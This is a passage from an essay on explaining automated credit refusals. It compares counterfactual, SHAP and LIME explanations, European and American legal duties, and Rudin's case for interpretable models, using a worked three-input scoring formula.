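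This may not meet the hospital's own requirement. In Dhar and colleagues' example, a recent emergency admission adds 0.24 to the prediction, low sodium 0.18 and high blood pressure 0.15. Nobody can undo the admission, and although doctors can treat low sodium, SHAP describes the model rather than the illness, so the chart is no evidence that treatment would keep this patient out of hospital. Dhar and colleagues do warn that clinicians may over-trust such explanations and fail to notice when the model's reasoning is not causal.

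A more obvious fault in the sample sentence is that its factors don't match the chart's. It attributes the risk to the emergency visit, low sodium and "multiple prior readmissions", but prior readmissions are not among the chart's three main drivers, and it omits high blood pressure, which is. A requirement that the text name the same factors as the chart would have caught this error, while "the explanation must be clear" would not. The error appeared in a paper about careful explanation design, so it could also appear in a hospital's software.

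Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that building for the clinician leaves the patient out. A lender could easily leave applicants out in the same way, by designing a good screen for its loan officers and sending applicants information that wasn't designed for them.

### Matching requirements to readers and uses

*XAI Desiderata for Trustworthy AI* (Krutský, Němeček and colleagues, 2025) reduces a list of seventeen properties to six. An explanation should be faithful to the model, robust (small changes in the input should not overturn it), intuitive to lay people, verifiable against expert knowledge, actionable, and scalable to large models. The paper treats faithfulness as essential in every case, while the priority of the other five depends on how the deployer uses the system and what the reader wants from the explanation.

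| Starting point | Requirements to put first, after faithfulness |
|---|---|
| Use: safety-critical systems | Robust, verifiable |
| Use: surveillance and control | Intuitive |
| Use: access to rights or resources | Verifiable, actionable |
| Use: influencing behaviour | Actionable |
| Reader: deployer checking the model against its own expertise | Robust, verifiable |
| Reader: decision subject who wants a different outcome | Intuitive, actionable |
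| Reader: auditor checking compliance | Verifiable, scalable |
| Reader: developer improving the model | Actionable, scalable |

A credit refusal concerns access to resources, and the applicant wants a different outcome, so her explanation should be faithful, verifiable, actionable and intuitive. The attribution that started from a clean record showed that her debt and her missed payment each lowered her score by ten points. This is not actionable on its own, because she cannot tell that paying off the debt would have been enough unless she also learns that she fell exactly ten points short.

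Krutský and colleagues also show why a deployer should set its requirements early. They imagine a school considering camera software to detect cheating. If the software is a single neural network that works directly on the video, the school may have to settle for maps of important pixels. If there is still time to choose the model, the developers could build one that first extracts facial features and then judges them, which would make counterfactuals about those features possible. The ICO likewise wants organisations to decide what they need to explain before they design or buy a system.

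The scheme has gaps that matter to the applicant. It treats changing the outcome as the decision subject's main purpose, so it offers little to someone who accepts that she cannot change the outcome but thinks the rule is unjust. Krutský and colleagues leave out whether people have a way to object, because that is a feature of the whole system rather than the explanation method. They also leave out whether an explanation can be stored, on the grounds that a computer can save anything. That is true, but the applicant cannot use an explanation at an appeal if the lender did not save it.

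### Requirements that depend on other requirements

Zhang, Wang and Hermanns (2026), in *Bridging the Disciplinary Gap in Explainable AI*, argue that many requirements depend on others. They draw these dependencies as a graph, in which an arrow from faithfulness to accountability, for example, would mean that nobody can usefully pursue accountability until explanations are faithful. A method's strength on one of the six properties may therefore not make up for weakness on another.

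They hold that trust and accountability depend on more basic properties such as faithfulness and robustness. Of their two worked graphs, the one for human oversight ends in responsibility and performance, and the one for legal audits ends in legal compliance and informed consent. Neither ends in accountability, so the lender would have to draw its own graph for that.

Suppose the lender recorded the missed payment by mistake. To hold the lender to account, the applicant needs somebody with the power to correct the decision. That person has to see that the mistake made a difference, which requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that matches the calculation behind the refusal. Checking that match requires the lender's records. A faithful explanation is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because the applicant may still have nobody to appeal to.

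Zhang and colleagues then ask whether each requirement can be tested, meaning whether it has a clear definition, a formal statement, an algorithm and a measure. They judge that faithfulness and robustness meet these conditions but understandability does not, because researchers discuss it widely without agreeing on what it means. This is a problem for a lender in Europe, where the law depends heavily on whether people can understand what they receive. Until researchers agree on a definition, the lender will have to test understanding directly, by asking readers questions about the letter.

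The arrows come from expert judgement, not data, and Zhang and colleagues accept that other experts might draw them differently. But if they are right about faithfulness, the lender should reject any unfaithful method, however clear or cheap it is, and compare only the methods that remain.

### When people choose the wrong explanation

So far, an expert has chosen the explanation for the applicant, but some systems offer her a menu and let her choose. Vlases and Morrison (2026), in *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI*, argue that people cannot do this reliably. A person starts with a question in ordinary language, such as "Why did you turn me down?", and can't match it to a technique without knowing what each technique can answer.

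They describe her situation as

ω = (x, y, φ)

where x is the input, y is the output and φ is the gap in her understanding, including her reason for wanting to fill it. Out of all the available techniques, E, only a subset, E*(ω), can fill that gap. The selection problem arises when the chosen technique, ê, lies outside the subset:

ê ∉ E*(ω)

Suppose the applicant suspects that the missed payment is a clerical error. Here x is an income of 30, a debt of 5 and one missed payment, y is the refusal, and φ is whether the lender has its facts right. If she picks "What could I change?" from the menu, she learns that she would have passed with an income of 40. This is true but does not help her determine φ. The system cannot detect that she picked a question that doesn't address her suspicion, because it receives only her choice.

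Vlases and Morrison propose having a language model take a person's question in their own words and pass it to a suitable explanation technique. They sketch such a tool for medical images but offer no user study to support the proposal, and they call for research on how often people choose badly. The tool could also misread a question, since it would have only the person's words to go on. A further concern in lending is that the lender would run the tool and might prefer some questions to others.

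The lender can still test its explanations against their condition. It could collect real questions from refused applicants, ask independent reviewers which explanations would answer each one, and count how often its own arrangement provides one of those explanations.

### What European law requires

The law sets some of the lender's requirements. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation, until the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

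A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated her credit standing as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet, the firm that made the assessment, later gave her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the court in Vienna that heard her case, this information indicated very good credit standing, although the actual profile had led to the refusal. The firm's explanation therefore did not seem to match the assessment behind the decision.

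The Vienna court asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert said the firm should give CK her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the firm should also list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice how much of this the GDPR requires.

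The Court of Justice answered in paragraphs 57 to 66 of its judgment. CK had a genuine right to an explanation of how the mechanism worked and of the result it reached for her. The firm had to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. The complexity of the calculation was no excuse for failing to do so. The Court added that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the firm to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to endorsing a counterfactual explanation.

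The Court rejected both a complex formula and a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It reasoned that the right exists to help people understand a decision so that they can give their point of view and contest it. Few people could tell from a long formula what had counted against them, and a description of every step would make it hard to find the few that mattered. The credit formula has three inputs and might be simple enough to be acceptable, but the lender would be safer explaining it in words.

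According to the judgment, a separate part of the same article gives the applicant access to her data so that she can check they are correct, so she can ask for the data as well as the explanation. If Dun & Bradstreet's real profile of CK differed from the result it had given her, the firm also had to explain the difference. The lender must therefore explain the run of the model that led to the refusal, not a new calculation made to answer the applicant's letter. Where a firm claims that information is a trade secret, a regulator or court sees it and decides how much the person may have.

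Sheh and Monteath distrust explanations that a separate module produces by observing the model from outside, and argue that explanations used for compliance should come from the decision process itself. The Court did not require this, so a counterfactual that an analyst found by feeding trial inputs to the model could still satisfy the judgment, provided it is true of the model that made the decision.

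### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The GDPR right leaves out many decisions that a person makes with a machine's help. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some of them. When a deployer relies on a high-risk system to make a decision that significantly affects someone, and that person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she is entitled to a clear and meaningful explanation from the deployer of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include assessing people's creditworthiness. It also lists critical infrastructure, but Article 86 exempts it. The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. Krutský and colleagues note that lawyers dispute whether the Act obliges anyone to use XAI methods.

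It is harder to say whether the applicant can rely on Article 86 now. Under the original Article 113 of the EU AI Act, most of the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union adopted Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus, after companies and governments complained that the necessary technical standards were not ready. For the uses in Annex III, the Omnibus delayed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the main rules for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, and the amended Article 113 does not mention it. The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, reads the Omnibus as changing only the dates of obligations it specifically addresses. On that reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026.

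Article 86 may not help the applicant for some time. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are in the part of Chapter III that was postponed to December 2027. A lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until then. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit.

The lender has a better argument in the amended Article 111. If a company supplied or began using a high-risk system before the date the Chapter III rules apply, the Act covers that system only once its design changes significantly after that date. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A private lender with a scoring model already in service could therefore claim that it owes no explanation under Article 86 until it redesigns the model. The text leaves room for dispute on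 both points, so a lender should not rely on a date when planning its explanations.

### What American law requires

In the United States, the duty to explain a credit refusal is decades older than the current debate about AI. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons. Under Regulation B, the lender normally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify her of its decision. It must either give its principal reasons in the notice or tell her that she can ask for them. It may not simply say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or that its internal policies ruled her out.

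The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a lender gives for denying credit to describe factors it actually considered or scored. It advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice could list only "payment history". The applicant would then know where to look for a mistake, but not what would have been enough for approval.

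The commentary also lets lenders choose how to identify the principal reasons. They may, for example, list the factors on which she fell furthest below applicants who only just passed. Suppose those applicants average an income of 40, a debt of 10 and no missed payments, which gives them a score of 40 + 40 − 20 = 60. She is ten points behind them on income, ten behind on missed payments and ten ahead on debt. Her notice would list income and payment history, whereas the attribution that started from a clean record listed debt and payment history.

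The duty to give specific reasons applies whatever kind of model the lender uses. In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, stated that lenders may not use complex algorithms if doing so leaves them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. The circular is only guidance, and the agency can withdraw it, but the duty would remain because an Act of Congress imposes it.

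### Requirements for the credit refusal

A lender that wanted to satisfy the moral claims and both bodies of law could write down the following requirements. The pass marks are invented, and a real lender would have to justify its own.

| Requirement | Main source | The explanation fails if |
|---|---|---|
| True of this decision | GDPR; every moral ground | The stored model does not return 50 for her stored inputs, or a change that the letter recommends would not get her approved |
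| Shows the facts used | GDPR; practical agency | The letter omits her income, debt or missed payment, or the value on file |
| Gives specific reasons | American credit law | It says only that she scored below 60, or cites a factor that the formula does not use |
| Justifies the rule | Informed self-advocacy | It gives no reason for counting a missed payment against her |
| Offers a usable change | Autonomy | It names no change that she could make, and does not admit that there is none |
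| Makes sense to readers | GDPR | Fewer than eight in ten trial readers can say what counted against her and what she could contest |
| Answers the question asked | The selection problem | Reviewers find that more than one reply in ten answers a different question |
| Works equally well across groups | Fairness | Its accuracy, or readers' understanding of it, differs by more than five points between groups |
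| Identifies who is answerable | Accountability; the ICO's guidance | She cannot tell who has the power to change the decision |
| Can be reproduced | Accountability | An auditor cannot rebuild the explanation from the lender's records |

None of the three explanations she might have received would pass on its own. The counterfactual leaves out her debt and her missed payment. The attribution leaves out her income and does not show what would have been enough. The formula, filled in with her figures, shows every fact but gives no reason for the rule, and some readers would struggle with it. The lender could combine the three in a one-page letter because its model has only three inputs. With hundreds of inputs, hardly anyone could follow a letter that showed every fact used.

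## Interpretable model or explained opaque model

A lender whose model has hundreds of inputs can try to give applicants readable reasons by adding a post-hoc explanation to the model or by switching to an interpretable one. It has to choose between these before picking an explanation method, because an interpretable model may not need one. But switching could hurt some applicants if the interpretable model makes more mistakes than the opaque one.

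### Rudin's argument

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) makes the best-known argument for switching to an interpretable model. She starts from the claim that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If a surrogate model matched the opaque model's calculation in every case, the lender could use the surrogate instead. A surrogate that agrees with the opaque model 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and an applicant cannot tell whether hers is one of them.

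Rudin uses COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, to show how a surrogate can rely on different inputs from the model it explains. ProPublica journalists fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, with race among the inputs, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race. Race is correlated with age and criminal history, so a surrogate could give weight to race even if COMPAS does not.

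This argument works best against surrogate models, since the lender can check a counterfactual explanation against the model itself. Rudin objects to counterfactuals because the applicant needs to hear about the change she would find easiest, but the lender rarely knows whether she would rather earn more or pay off debt. How often post-hoc explanations mislead people in practice is a separate, empirical question.

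Rudin adds that a judge who cannot see inside COMPAS may not realise that it leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and so may not correct for the omission. She also notes that COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, which staff type in by hand. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain a mistake, compared with about 3% of forms for the credit formula, which has three inputs.

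Rudin calls it a myth that interpretable models have to be less accurate. For data with meaningful inputs, such as age or income, she finds little difference in accuracy between simple and complex methods. Her main example is a model with three rules that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS. However, Rudin also says that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison is therefore good evidence against paying for a secret model, but weaker evidence about whether complexity improves accuracy.

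Rudin's credit example is more relevant to the lender. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition in which entrants had to predict loan defaults with an opaque model and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did as well, and one of them won a prize. A single decision tree in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also matches opaque models on FICO's data, with an accuracy of 72.3%.

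Interpretable models can also be larger than a three-line rule. Rudin describes a credit model made of many separate rules, any one of which is enough for a refusal. The lender would show the applicant only the rule that applied to her, such as a short credit history combined with a past bad debt. This would avoid having to fit hundreds of inputs into a letter. But if two rules applied to her and the lender mentioned only one, she could fix that problem and still be refused.

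### Why an accurate simple model often exists

Rudin's explanation for these results involves the Rashomon set, the collection of different models that fit the same data about equally well. The name comes from a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event, and the statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models. In symbols, the set is

R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

where F is the collection of models under consideration, L(f) is a model's error on the training data, f* is the model with the least error, and θ is how much extra error the analyst will tolerate. If the best model gets 14% of cases wrong and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that gets 15% or fewer wrong.

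*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Each model can be represented as a point, with models that behave alike close together. If every complex model has a simple one within some distance δ, then a ball of radius δ around any complex model contains a simple model. When the whole ball fits inside the Rashomon set, that simple model must be accurate, because every model in the set is. A larger set has room for more separate balls and so contains more simple models.

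Noise in the data tends to make the set larger, according to *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025). Loan repayment is noisy because people lose jobs or fall ill, which no application form could predict, so even the best model makes many mistakes and many other models perform almost as well. The paper adds that the effect may be weaker for problems with little noise. The assumption about nearby simple models is also plausible for a table of incomes and debts but much less so for photographs, where no short rule about individual pixels will pick out a dog.

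Proving that a good simple model exists does not find it. Rudin describes one way to search, which is to minimise

share of training cases misclassified + λ × size of the model

where size might be the number of conditions in a set of rules. If λ is 0.01, the search adds a condition only when it removes at least one percentage point of error. The problem is hard for computers in general, although Rudin's three-rule model took under a minute to find. A lender can first check whether a search is likely to succeed. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several very different algorithms on the data. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large.

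A large Rashomon set also makes it harder for the lender to justify its choice of formula. Suppose a formula that leaves out debt predicts repayment as well as the original. It would give the applicant 40 + 30 − 10 = 60, and she would pass. The lender could explain its original formula perfectly and still have no good answer if she asked why it had not used the one without debt.

### How large the gap is

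Recent results on tabular data (data in rows and columns, like a lender's records) mostly support Rudin, who was writing before the latest opaque models existed. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares models that screen for heart disease using health survey answers. The interpretable model, an explainable boosting machine, adds up a separate contribution from each input, and people can inspect each contribution as a curve. It scored 0.8430. XGBoost and CatBoost, two opaque models that combine many decision trees, scored 0.8430 and 0.8439. TabICL, a tabular foundation model (a neural network trained in advance so that it can work on new tables straight away), scored 0.8440. These differences are all under 0.005, and the researchers had decided beforehand that a difference that small would not matter.

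*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) describes a version of TabICL that predicts by taking a weighted average of past outcomes. Its accuracy on 55 datasets was 82.88%, within 0.2% of the original TabICL's. A lender could use it to show an applicant which past borrowers counted most in her case. A neural network would still determine which borrowers resembled her, so she could follow only the last step. Another design, *XNNTab* (2025), outperformed older interpretable models on nearly all its test datasets and performed as well as XGBoost or slightly worse.

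The opaque models are improving too. In *Light-Weight Benchmarks Reveal the Hidden Hardware Cost of Zero-Shot Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), tabular foundation models typically gained less than one percentage point over well-tuned decision-tree methods. *TabAbax* (2026) includes a leaderboard of 99 methods on 51 datasets. By November 2026, a foundation model called Kumo-Tabular was winning 95% of its comparisons there, while TabPFN-2.6, which is newer than the TabPFN version in the heart study, had an average rank of only 24. A win rate doesn't measure the size of the wins, so interpretable models may still be close behind. But a lender whose interpretable model matched the opaque models of 2025 can't assume that it also matches today's.

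The lender also cannot choose an interpretable model by reputation. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. Explainable boosting machines and a method that searches for formulas were best at predicting quantities. For sorting cases into two classes, such as people who will repay and people who won't, the best method varied by dataset, and standard measures of a dataset's complexity did not help identify it. The lender would therefore have to try several methods.

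An interpretable model that performs slightly worse on average can do much worse for a few people. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes a system with interpretable rules that helps allocate kidneys from deceased donors. Its accuracy was 0.014 below XGBoost's, and the average cost of its decisions was 9.1% higher. About two-thirds of the extra cost came from the 14.2% of kidneys on which only one of the system's two rule-based models was confident. If lending is similar, borderline applicants would bear most of the extra cost of an interpretable model.

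With images, even measuring the gap is hard. Concept bottleneck models are supposed to identify human concepts in a picture, such as "curved beak", and then classify the picture from those concepts alone. In *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) note that these models often lose accuracy compared with opaque ones. They also found that some exceeded 85% accuracy on a set of everyday images when the "concepts" were random strings of letters. In those models, the steps from image to concepts and from concepts to answer are both linear, so training can merge them into a single step that doesn't depend on what the concepts mean.

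Saralajew and Pastor (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, found a related problem in the standard set of bird photographs. Models usually train on one list of features per species. These lists match what people saw in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. Classifiers trained on what people saw named the right species only about 37% of the time. High accuracy from a supposedly interpretable image model is therefore poor evidence that it uses the concepts it displays. Rudin's example for images is a network that compares parts of a picture with typical parts from its training photographs. It was roughly as accurate as the opaque networks it came from.

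### The case for keeping the opaque model

Much of the opposition comes from medical ethics. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare* (Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt, 2024), a systematic review in *BMC Medical Ethics*, collected 44 papers on whether AI systems that support medical decisions must be explainable. Twenty-seven rejected a general requirement, though ten of those said it depended on the context. Seventeen supported one, but only three of them insisted on interpretable models. Rudin's position may still be right, but only a minority of these papers share it.

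Freyer and colleagues trace a central objection to the philosopher Alex John London, who argued in 2019 that medicine often does without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieved pain, and lithium for half a century without knowing why it steadied mood. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed it was false. London concluded that hospitals should test an opaque system on the specific task they want it for, much as they would test a drug, because choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk.

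In a well-known case, a neural network that predicted pneumonia deaths learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred less accurate models in which they could see such a pattern and correct it. London replied that the prediction was right for patients receiving standard care and became dangerous only if someone used it to decide who needed that care. He also worried that people might mistake a correlation in a readable model for a cause. Both sides have a point, but the network would have passed a test against past records, since the records contained the same pattern, and a trial on patients might have revealed the problem only after harming some of them.

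London's alternative is also harder to carry out in lending than in medicine. A drug trial follows the patients who did not get the drug, but a lender sees repayments only from people it approved, so it cannot use its ordinary records to test the model's predictions about the applicants it refused.

In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (*Philosophy & Technology*, 2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues object that people hold machines to a higher standard than they hold each other. A loan officer may be swayed by an applicant's clothes without noticing, and a judge's written reasons may hide the real ones, but nobody expects either to describe what happened in their brain. They support a right to explanation but think a machine should give the sort of reasons people give, such as which factors counted most. They also think that demanding to see its inner workings could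 keep better systems out of use.

This is a good reply to anyone who would ban opaque models and let equally opaque people decide instead. It is weaker when the lender is choosing between two models. If a scorecard predicts as well as the opaque model, the opacity of loan officers' decisions is no reason to reject the scorecard. Some of the papers in Freyer and colleagues' review reject the comparison, arguing that doctors can at least offer useful information about how they decided, and that hidden factors are more likely to distort the evidence for an AI system than the evidence for a drug.

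According to the same review, critics of post-hoc methods disagree about what hospitals should do. Some think these methods create false confidence and conclude that hospitals should rely on testing and openness about risks. Others share this criticism but conclude, with Rudin, that hospitals should use only interpretable models. Authors also disagree about whether a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability justifies opaque models. Some think it does, while others reply that nobody has properly demonstrated the trade-off. The recent results support the second group for many kinds of tabular data, but they don't settle the question for medical images.

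*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* responds to the charge that prioritizing interpretability is a "lethal prejudice" by pointing out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. This preference matters even to someone who cares only about accuracy, because a system cannot help patients if doctors refuse to use it. *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), however, rejects the argument that medical AI must be explainable because people are owed reasons for decisions about their vital interests. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* attributes the stalemate in this debate partly to a lack of data and recommends judging each use separately.

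### Counting the errors that remain

A lender can make such a judgement by counting the errors that remain after applicants have had a chance to contest them. Suppose 10,000 people apply. A scorecard classifies 85% of them correctly and makes 1,500 errors, while an opaque model classifies 86% correctly and makes 1,400. Suppose also that readable reasons let applicants get 10% of the scorecard's errors corrected, while post-hoc explanations let them get only 2% of the opaque model's corrected. The scorecard then leaves 1,500 × 0.90 = 1,350 errors and the opaque model leaves 1,400 × 0.98 = 1,372, so the less accurate model leaves 22 fewer.

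These numbers are invented, and modest changes to them reverse the result.

| Change to the example | Errors left by the scorecard | Errors left by the opaque model | Better on this count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 1,372 | Scorecard |
| Readable reasons correct only 5% | 1,425 | 1,372 | Opaque model |
| Post-hoc explanations correct 5% | 1,350 | 1,330 | Opaque model |
| The opaque model is right 87% of the time | 1,350 | 1,274 | Opaque model |
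| The opaque model is right 85.2% of the time, and readable reasons correct only 5% | 1,425 | 1,450 | Scorecard |

In general, the scorecard leaves fewer errors when

Eₛ(1 − cₛ) < Eₒ(1 − cₒ)

where E is the number of errors each model makes, c is the share that people get corrected, and the subscripts stand for the scorecard and the opaque model. With the original accuracies and a 2% correction rate for post-hoc explanations, readable reasons have to correct more than about 8.5% of the scorecard's errors.

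That may be a lot to ask. People rarely appeal against a loan they should not have got, so nearly all the corrections will be to wrongful refusals. If wrongful refusals make up half of the scorecard's 1,500 errors, applicants have to overturn one in five of those refusals to reach 150. Many errors also can't be corrected with any explanation. A letter can expose a missed payment that never happened, but it can't reveal that someone predicted to default will find a better job next year. Noise therefore both helps and hurts Rudin's case, since it makes an accurate scorecard more likely to exist but leaves fewer errors that applicants can correct by reading the reasons.

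Appeals can also introduce mistakes. If readable reasons helped 22 people persuade the lender to reverse correct refusals, the scorecard would lose its advantage. The count also weights all errors equally, although a wrongful refusal mainly harms the applicant and a wrongful approval may harm both sides. And it leaves out the value of explaining a correct refusal, which the lender is also obliged to do under the argument from self-advocacy.

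To replace the invented numbers, a lender would start by testing several interpretable and several opaque models on the same past applicants, none of whom it had used for training. The test has to be large, because with 1,000 applicants each accuracy figure would be uncertain by about two percentage points either way, twice the gap in the example. The lender would also need to lend to a small random sample of people it would normally refuse, to find out how many refusals are mistakes. To estimate the correction rates, it could randomly assign live applicants to one model of each kind and have independent reviewers check which appeals corrected an error and which created one.

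Few lenders would do all this without being required to. Rudin proposes that the law forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. Her milder proposal would require any organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable models are on the same task. A regulator would then know the accuracy gap but would still have to ask about corrections.

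## Honesty: is the explanation true of the model?

A lender that keeps its opaque model has to explain refusals with a separate method, and it needs to know whether that method describes the model correctly. An incorrect explanation can't help the applicant plan or object, and it will mislead an auditor.

### Why a convincing falsehood is worse than silence

An explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what the model did. If the lender told the refused applicant that she had not lived at her address long enough, she would probably believe it, because lenders often ask about this. But the formula has no input for addresses. A true explanation can also sound absurd, as it would if a real model used the time of day she applied.

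If she believes the false explanation, she may stay where she is for another year, reapply and score 50 again. She is also unlikely to check her payment record, where the mistake might be. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, point out that a false explanation will not help someone do better next time, and that a deployer may even design one to make a decision impossible to contest. If the lender had told her nothing, she would at least know she had no answer and could keep asking. She loses the year even if the lender believed its own software and was careless rather than dishonest.

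Developers can see at a glance whether an explanation is plausible, but checking whether it is faithful to the model takes work. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* notes that most of the original experiments for layer-wise relevance propagation, a popular attribution method, were designed to show the visual quality of its results. Judging an explanation by its appearance is least reliable when the model has learned something wrong, because a faithful explanation will then look wrong too.

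*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), the paper that introduced LIME, describes a classifier that sorted online posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out test posts correctly, but LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. An explanation that highlighted "church" would have been more convincing, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on these words.

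### How LIME works

To explain one output, LIME makes many variations on the input, asks the opaque model for its output on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving most weight to the variations closest to the real case. For a text, the variations leave out some of the words. For a photograph, they grey out some of the patches. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model g that minimises

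L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the opaque model, x is the case, L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, such as the number of inputs g uses. For a simple model that is a weighted sum,

L = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² ÷ σ²)

Here z is a variation, z′ is the same variation in simplified form (such as a list of the words that remain), and D is its distance from the real case. The width σ sets how quickly a variation's influence falls with distance.

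Ribeiro and colleagues regard faithfulness near the case as essential, but accept that a short explanation usually can't be faithful everywhere. They note that if the model behaves irregularly even close to the case, no weighted sum will fit it. LIME also can't explain a model that labels sepia photographs "retro", because the colour belongs to the whole picture and not to any patch. They suggest measuring how well the simple model fits the variations and showing readers the result.

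Someone also has to choose the width, and the credit formula shows how much the explanation can depend on that choice. Suppose the lender gives LIME only the decisions, not the scores, and varies the applicant's income from 25 to 35 and her debt from 3 to 7, keeping her missed payment unchanged. The best of these imaginary applicants scores 40 + 35 − 6 − 10 = 59. The model rejects all of them, so LIME gives every input a weight of zero. With wider variations, some applicants would pass and the weights would no longer all be zero.

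### How SHAP works

SHAP starts from the average output for a reference group and divides the difference between that average and the applicant's own output among her inputs. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it as revealing the inputs one at a time and recording how the expected output changes. The order of revealing can matter, so SHAP averages over every possible order. The contribution of input i is

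φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S of inputs that leaves out i. M is the number of inputs, |S| is the number in the set, and v(S) is the output an analyst would expect knowing only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Three inputs have only six orders, but hundreds of inputs have far too many to try, so the software usually estimates the sum from a sample.

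Lundberg and Lee show that only one way of assigning additive contributions to inputs has three attractive properties. The contributions and the starting average must sum to the model's output. A missing input must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution must not fall. This result holds only once somebody has defined v, the function that assigns a value to each subset of the inputs, so it does not show that SHAP finds the true contributions.

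How "unknown" is defined is often the most consequential choice in SHAP, according to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026). When an applicant's income is "unknown", the analyst can fill it in from the whole reference group, or only from people whose other details match hers. The two approaches agree only if the inputs are independent of one another. *GRANITE* (2026) gives a small example in which an input that simply adds to the output is also credited with part of the effect of a correlated input. Earlier work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that matching on other details can assign a large contribution to an input the model ignores. A lender that used matching could therefore tell an applicant that her postcode counted against her when the model did not use it.

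### One refusal, several correct attributions

For a weighted sum like the credit formula, if the analyst treats the inputs as independent, SHAP reduces to

contribution = weight × (applicant's value − reference average)

Suppose the lender compares the applicant with everyone who applied. They average an income of 40, a debt of 4 and 0.2 missed payments, and their mean score is 40 + 40 − 8 − 2 = 70. Her contributions are

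income: 1 × (30 − 40) = −10

debt: −2 × (5 − 4) = −2

missed payments: −10 × (1 − 0.2) = −8

The contributions add up to −20, which takes the score from 70 to her 50. Income is the main reason. If the lender instead compares her with people it only just approved, whose mean score is 60, the contributions become −2, −6 and −2, and debt is the main reason. Those people average an income of 32, a debt of 2 and 0.8 missed payments. The table adds the clean record from her original attribution and the borderline group from the American notice, whose members had higher incomes and more debt.

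| Compared with | Reference score | Income | Debt | Missed payments | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants (40, 4, 0.2) | 70 | −10 | −2 | −8 | Income |
| Just-approved applicants (32, 2, 0.8) | 60 | −2 | −6 | −2 | Debt |
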